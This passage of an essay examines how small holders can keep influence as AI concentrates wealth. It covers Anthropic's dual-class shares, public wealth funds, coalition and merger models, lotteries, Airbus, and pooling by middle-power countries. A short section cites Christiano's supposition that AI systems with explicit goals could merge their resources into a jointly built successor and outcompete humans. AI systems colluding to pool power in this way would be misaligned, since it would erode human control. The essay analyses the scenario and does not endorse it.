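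Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). But the whole offering was only about 6% of Anthropic, so individuals could get little more than 1% of the company this way. The offer price was $83 and trading opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), so investors who received shares in the offering gained about $28 billion before the rest of the public could buy. The opening price briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. For a buyer at that price to make ten times their money, the company would have to be worth over $20 trillion.

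Index funds have even less choice about the price. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) reports that funds tracking $5.79 trillion in assets had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days. Morningstar, an investment research company, valued SpaceX at only $780 billion. If Morningstar was right, a fund that paid the offer price got shares worth less than half of what it spent of its savers' money. Listing lets small holders share in a company's later growth, but they may already have paid for that growth in the share price.

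### Owning shares without having a say

A share can carry cash-flow rights (a claim on profits) and control rights (a say in decisions). Companies can separate the two by issuing more than one class of shares, which usually leaves the founders with most of the votes. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

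Anthropic has five classes, and four of them show how far the separation can go:

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | At most 49.9% in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on almost everything |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

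Lichtenberg reports that the company warns Class A shareholders in its listing document that their votes will usually not affect the result. Their 49.9% of the votes gives them no voting power, just as a holder with 40% has none against a holder with 60%. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree, in which case the founders' votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

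The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the votes. Even large outside shareholders such as Amazon and Google have no more say as Class N holders than someone with a single Class A share.

Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body meant to balance the interests of the public with those of stockholders. The founders' share carries the right to elect the directors that the trust does not. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the board can refuse the trust's choice for one seat and let employees decide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A small shareholder who worries about AI safety may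 prefer this arrangement to control by investors, but would have no more say under it.

Shareholders can lose voting power without losing money. Lichtenberg reports that since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This doesn't show that founder control improves performance, because founders of promising companies may find it easier to demand control.

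Index funds separate money from votes even when a company has only one class of shares. If a fund owns 10% of a company on behalf of 20 million savers, the fund's manager normally decides how to cast all the votes. Those votes have more power as a block than they would if scattered among the savers, but the power is the manager's to use. A saver who disagrees can move to another fund, but can't sell one company's shares and keep the rest of the fund.

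A saver can therefore keep a millionth of the stock market's wealth and have no say in any company. This wealth is still what Christiano calls flexible influence, because the saver can spend it on lobbying or anything else for sale. But it is a poor substitute for shareholder votes if the most important decisions are about how an AI company uses its own systems.

### Public funds and universal shareholding

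Governments could also give people a stake in AI companies. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens.

| Proposal | Who gets the income | Citizens' control over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Everyone, in cash | They elect the government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state, which may pay it out or fund services | The state also acts for them as a shareholder |
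| Universal basic capital | Each citizen, from their own shares | They vote their own shares, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Each citizen | They can also shut down equipment they own |

A sovereign wealth fund can overcome some of the disadvantages that small investors face. Trammell and Ho point out that if only large investors can buy into private companies, one public fund could manage everyone's money more efficiently than millions of small accounts. It could also coordinate citizens' votes as shareholders.

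US Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a fund that would take 50% of the stock of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the fund would receive voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. Those terms matter because a fund holding only Anthropic's Class A shares, however many, would lose every vote to the founders' single share.

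President Trump and OpenAI have discussed a voluntary alternative, in which companies would donate shares to a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports industry estimates that the stake would be between 1% and 5%. A stake of that size would give the public some income but almost no control.

Even the larger stake would bring in little at first. At a valuation of $2 trillion, half of Anthropic is worth about $3,000 per American. A 5% return on that half would produce $50 billion a year, or 0.4% of the almost $12 trillion US workers earned in 2024. Prospect uses the wage figure to argue that replacing lost incomes would quickly cost more than an AI boom could provide. The fund's income would rise if AI companies captured much more of the economy, which is when people would need it most.

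Citizens would receive this income only if the law required it. Fortune (2026) notes that income from the US government's existing shareholdings returns to the government without any specific use set in advance. Officials would also control a fund's votes, and citizens would influence those officials through elections, where a poor person's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. In principle, this gives small holders more than proportional influence, but only while the government answers to voters.

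Universal basic capital depends less on the government's continued goodwill, since citizens would own their shares directly. But people could lose their stake by selling it, so the government might restrict sales. Ownership would also be scattered. If 300 million people each held an equal part of half a company, none could change a decision alone, and a single owner of the other half could outvote them whenever any of them failed to vote.

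Trammell and Ho think it may be too pessimistic to assume that people must control capital to keep receiving income. Rich countries already make large, lasting payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Those payments are evidence that a group can keep an income without economic power, but most voters in those countries still work or expect to grow old.

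## Pooling, mergers and coalitions among small holders

Small holders can also form a large organisation. Suppose influence is proportional to the square of resources, and fifty holders with 1% of resources each face a single holder with 50%. Acting separately, the fifty get about 2% of the influence in total. If they combine without losing any resources and act as one, they get 50%, so an equal division gives each its proportional 1%.

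Real pools lose some of their resources to meetings, contracts and compromises. The table shows the fifty's combined influence after such losses, under these steep returns and under milder ones.

| Resources lost to pooling | Influence proportional to x² | Influence proportional to x^1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| They don't pool | 2% | 40% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 47% |
| 30% | 33% | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 32% |

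With steeply increasing returns, a pool of fifty holders that wastes half its resources still gets ten times as much influence as its members would have in total if they acted separately. With mildly increasing returns, a pool is worth forming only if it wastes less than 30% of its resources.

### Free-riding

If a pool shares its gains equally among fifty members, a member who contributes a dollar that earns the pool $10 gets back only 20 cents. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that free-riding gets worse with size: "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests".

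*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) showed that Olson's conclusion depends on whether members have to divide the prize and on how quickly contributing becomes harder. A cash grant is worth less to each member of a larger group, but a tariff that raises an industry's prices by 10% helps each producer as much however many there are. A company that can borrow at a fixed interest rate pays the same for each extra dollar of lobbying, while a volunteer finds each extra hour harder to spare.

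In their model, a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each person decides how much to contribute. The table applies the model to a group of 80 people competing with a group of 20.

| Cost of effort to each person rises with | Chance that the 80 win a prize they must divide | Chance that they win a prize each enjoys in full |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 20% | 50% |
| Effort squared | 50% | 67% |
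| Effort cubed | 61% | 72% |

Olson's prediction that the larger group does worse holds only in the top left cell. Once costs rise faster than the square of effort, larger groups win more often whatever the prize. But because of free-riding, the group of 80 wins less than 80% of the time in every cell, which is below its proportional share, even where Esteban and Ray count it as the more effective group.

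Winning more often doesn't by itself make the members of a large group better off than those of a small one. If a group of 80 and a group of 20 each have a 50% chance of winning a $1,600 prize to be split equally among their members, each person in the larger group can expect $10 before counting effort, and each person in the smaller group can expect $40.

Small obstacles to taking part can bring Olson's result back. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) found that when taking part carries a small fixed burden, such as the time it takes to learn about an issue, large groups fail to provide a shared good if members have to divide enough of it. But *Organizing for Collective Action* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) found that when only the members themselves know how much of a burden contributing would be, a simple organisation of volunteers is close to the best that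 a large group can do, and that the best arrangements can achieve much more than an unorganised group. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory experiments in which groups of up to 100 people provided a shared good as well as small groups did. However, the stakes in a laboratory are low, and 100 people is still a small group compared with a country or an industry.

### When a merger loses money

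Firms can stop free-riding by merging, because one owner then collects all the gains. But *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) showed that a merger can make its members poorer.

Suppose ten identical firms each choose how much to sell, and the profit on each unit is $110 minus the total number of units sold. In equilibrium, each firm sells 10 units at a profit of $10 per unit, so it earns $100. If two firms merge, the new firm sells less than the two did, because it gains more from a higher price than either did alone. The others respond by selling more. Each of the nine firms now sells 11 units at a profit of $11 per unit, so the merged firm earns $121, whereas the two firms together used to earn $200. Each other firm's profit rises from $100 to $121, so every firm would rather let others merge.

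Eight firms that merge still earn less than they would separately, $756 instead of $800. Nine firms that merge earn $1,344 instead of $900. Ziss (2004), in *Horizontal mergers and successive oligopoly*, gives the general rule that, with this kind of demand, firms need at least 80% of the market to gain from merging.

The rule is sensitive to its assumptions. Ziss notes that mergers do better if outsiders can't expand cheaply, if the firms' products differ, or if the merged firm can commit to its output first. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* identifies a demand curve for which every merger is profitable.

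More importantly for small holders, the example leaves out savings from scale. If each firm also has a fixed cost of $90, two separate firms earn $20 between them and a merged one earns $31. Merging two firms is profitable whenever the fixed cost is above $79. The paradox is therefore mainly a warning to firms that merge to raise prices, and it applies much less to firms too small to cover their fixed costs.

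A joint venture can achieve some of the savings of a full merger. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) finds that both arrangements let firms drop duplicate projects and spend the money on new ones. Firms in a research venture can keep competing for customers, which is usually better for consumers.

### Coalitions that shed members

Once a pool succeeds, a majority of its members may prefer to divide the gains among fewer people. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, studied how coalitions form when nobody can make a binding promise. In their model, any coalition with more than half the power can permanently exclude everyone else, and its members then share the prize in proportion to their power. The coalition can also exclude some of its own members later.

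A coalition of two is almost never stable, because the stronger member can exclude the weaker. A coalition of three with powers 3, 4 and 5 is stable. Any two members could exclude the third, but the stronger of those two could then exclude the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part.

Suppose there is also a fourth holder with a power of 10. It is stronger than any two of the others together, so it would soon expel any two that joined it in a coalition. The other three, with a combined power of 12, therefore exclude it. The holder with a power of 3 gets 25% of the prize, although it began with 14% of the power. But small holders don't always do well in this model. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest form a stable coalition and exclude the weakest.

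Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under majority rule, a coalition of nearly equal members is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63. A pool of 50 would therefore shrink to 31 once it no longer needed all its members against an outside rival. Requiring a larger majority to exclude members does not reliably prevent this, because it can stabilise a smaller coalition that then breaks away from a larger one.

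Davidson raises a similar problem in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. If growth accelerates with size, 51 of 100 equal holders could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Holders who foresaw this might prefer that nobody form the first coalition.

The model of Acemoglu and colleagues suggests that foresight would prevent the 51 from forming a coalition, but not a slightly larger group. Twenty of the 51 would refuse to join because they could expect a stable group of 31 to drop them. A group of 63 would be stable and could exclude the other 37.

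Davidson suggests that the leaders might go ahead anyway because they accept the risk, as coup plotters do, or because they can use AI to make commitments they can't break. He finds it more convincing that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, or that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off. Small holders in an ordinary company have a similar protection, since courts can stop a majority from confiscating their shares. The danger is greatest between countries, where no court can reliably enforce the agreement.

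### Staking everything on a draw

A fair lottery gives one person the benefits of scale without shared management, bargaining between partners, or the risk that a coalition will split. Each holder stakes its resources, and its chance of winning the whole pool equals its share of the stakes. If the fifty holders in the earlier example stake 1% each, one of them ends up with 50% and can match the large rival. Each small holder's expected influence rises from 0.04% to 1%.

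Rotating savings clubs work on a similar principle. Ten people might each pay in $100 a month and draw lots each month to decide which of those who have not yet won gets the $1,000. Each can buy something indivisible, such as a sewing machine, and most get it sooner than they would by saving alone.

Everyone in a savings club wins eventually, but a lottery for lasting influence might happen only once, leaving 49 of the 50 holders with nothing. Suppose a holder values influence at its square root, so that four times the influence is worth only twice as much. A certain 0.04% is then worth 0.2 to it, while a 2% chance of 50% is worth only 0.14. It would refuse the lottery, even though the lottery offers 25 times as much expected influence. Someone who wanted to fund as many hospitals as possible might accept, if each additional hospital mattered to them as much as the first.

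Holders can't spread this risk across many small lotteries without losing the concentration that made the lottery worthwhile. If each of the fifty divided its stake among 100 separate draws, it could expect about two wins, but each win would bring only 0.5% of resources, half of what the holder started with.

Distrust also limits these lotteries, because losers have to hand over what they staked and have no claim on the winner afterwards. A holder who thinks another participant might use 50% of the world's resources to harm it has good reason to stay out, even if the draw is fair.

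### Goals that are easy to combine

Some holders can pool much more easily than others. Christiano worried that AI systems with simple, explicit goals might agree on compromises that people can't. Suppose two AIs have 60 and 40 units of resources, and each can write its goal as a formula, U and V. They could jointly build a successor that maximises 0.6U + 0.4V and transfer all their resources to it. The successor would have one goal, so it would have no reason to split. Parents do something a little like this when they raise a child with some of each parent's values, but the result is much less predictable, and parents usually keep their resources until late in life.

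People can't write down everything they care about, so they have to rely on contracts, votes and institutions that others may later exploit. The comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* treats this as one of several ways some goals inherently make it easier to gain influence than others do.

Christiano expected joint ventures and lotteries to work well enough for people, and a lottery doesn't require anyone to put their values into words.

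A large majority loses little influence even if its pooling arrangements are wasteful. Suppose humans with 99 units of resources form 99 equal groups against an AI with 1 unit, and influence is proportional to the square of resources. If each group wastes 10% of its unit, humans still get 98.8% of the influence, and if each wastes half, they get 96%. But if fifty small holders pooled against a rival as large as all of them combined, wasting half their resources would cut their share from 50% to 20%. Christiano's reassurance is much stronger for humanity as a whole than for a minority trying to match a single large competitor.

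### An aircraft maker and a nuclear plant

Airbus began in 1970 as an equal partnership between French and West German companies, because no European manufacturer alone could match the American ones. Spain's CASA joined in 1971 with 4.2%. British Aerospace took 20% in 1979, leaving the French and German partners with 37.9% each. In 2003, Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing for the first time, by 305 to 281, so Spain had a small share of a world leader that it could not have built alone.

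The partnership also had predictable drawbacks. Governments lent Airbus money on terms that led to a long trade dispute, and in 2019 the World Trade Organization allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year. Designers in Hamburg and Toulouse used incompatible versions of the same software for the A380, so the wiring didn't fit. The resulting delays cost Airbus almost €5 billion in expected profit.

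In the US state of Georgia, 38 customer-owned electricity cooperatives have pooled on a smaller scale. They jointly own Oglethorpe Power, which has a 30% stake in the Vogtle nuclear plant. That stake gives them about 1,350 megawatts of capacity, or an average of 36 megawatts each. Each of the plant's two newest reactors produces about 1,100 megawatts, so an average cooperative could use only a thirtieth of one.

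Pooling gave the cooperatives a share of the plant's risks as well as its electricity. The two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. In 2022, Oglethorpe sued the largest owner, Georgia Power, over who should pay for the overruns, and they settled later that year. Airbus and Vogtle show that small holders can join projects far beyond their individual means, but each project had a company with its own capital and a clear duty to deliver something.

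Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European project to connect data and cloud services. Gaia-X had a standards association, many national agendas and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

### Pooling AI resources

Several groups now want "middle powers" to develop AI jointly, as European countries did with aircraft through Airbus. Middle powers are countries with substantial resources but far less AI capacity than the United States or China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership to build leading models. Because training is a fixed cost, countries can train one model together and each pay to run its own copies.

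The leading training run was projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Ten countries could share the cluster for about $2 billion each. But a partnership also has to pay for research and for the next cluster. Brookings estimates that a credible programme, focused on industrial AI and robots, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds can provide tens of billions.

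Even if small holders pooled everything they had, the total might be small. Abecassis and colleagues report that in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States together had computing power equivalent to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the American total of 1,079,000. That may be enough to reach a threshold, such as the computing power needed to train a useful model, but not to win a contest against a rival with 14 times as much.

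National efforts have not reached the frontier either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that by July 2026 neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had trained a model with enough estimated compute to meet California's legal definition of a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* concludes that competing in large general-purpose models costs too much for any single European actor.

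These proposals address free-riding differently. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) recommends a shared laboratory that would give its models away. That would help small holders everywhere, but a country could use the models without paying for them. Brookings prefers that members receive rights to shared computing and intellectual property in return for money, energy, data or promises to buy. It also suggests requiring a supermajority for large decisions, so that no member can dominate the others or hold up an agreement alone.

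Promises to buy may be easier to obtain than cash. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. The EU's current plan for up to seven large AI computing centres, by contrast, offers at most €10 billion of public money and aims to attract €20 billion from investors. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls the debate over a sovereign frontier project "unserious" because supporters have not planned for coercion by the United States or opposition at home. A pool that buys American chips remains exposed to American decisions. One example is Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

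In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, less than two weeks after the company had extended access to institutions in 15 countries. The government later reversed the order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) uses this episode to argue that countries should seek leverage in the supply chain, and that such leverage is valuable in almost every scenario. A country with an essential supplier may be able to bargain for access without partners. The member that a pool most needs therefore has a good reason to make its own deal.

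### Bargaining over data

Individuals could pool their data instead of money. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. They want journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users to let trusted organisations negotiate for them with AI companies over payment and what the companies may do with the data.

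Suppose an AI company needs the work of any 900 out of 1,000 similar writers. One writer who refuses to sell has no effect, and neither does a union of 50, because at least 900 others remain. A union of 300 leaves only 700, so the company has to negotiate. A union has no bargaining power until it has more than 100 members, which makes the first 100 hard to recruit.

Competition law may also be an obstacle, since it can prohibit competitors from jointly setting prices. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments for "safe harbour" rules that would protect such organisations. They also want producers to prevent companies from taking the same material without permission, because a strike achieves little if the company can copy the work from a public website.

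Their case rests mostly on economic theory and on older remedies such as copyright. Bargaining is more promising for new information, such as tomorrow's news or next year's medical research, than for text that AI companies already have. It also works best for groups that can withhold something distinctive. Even a union of all 1,000 writers may have little power if a company can replace them with AI-generated text or writers in another country.
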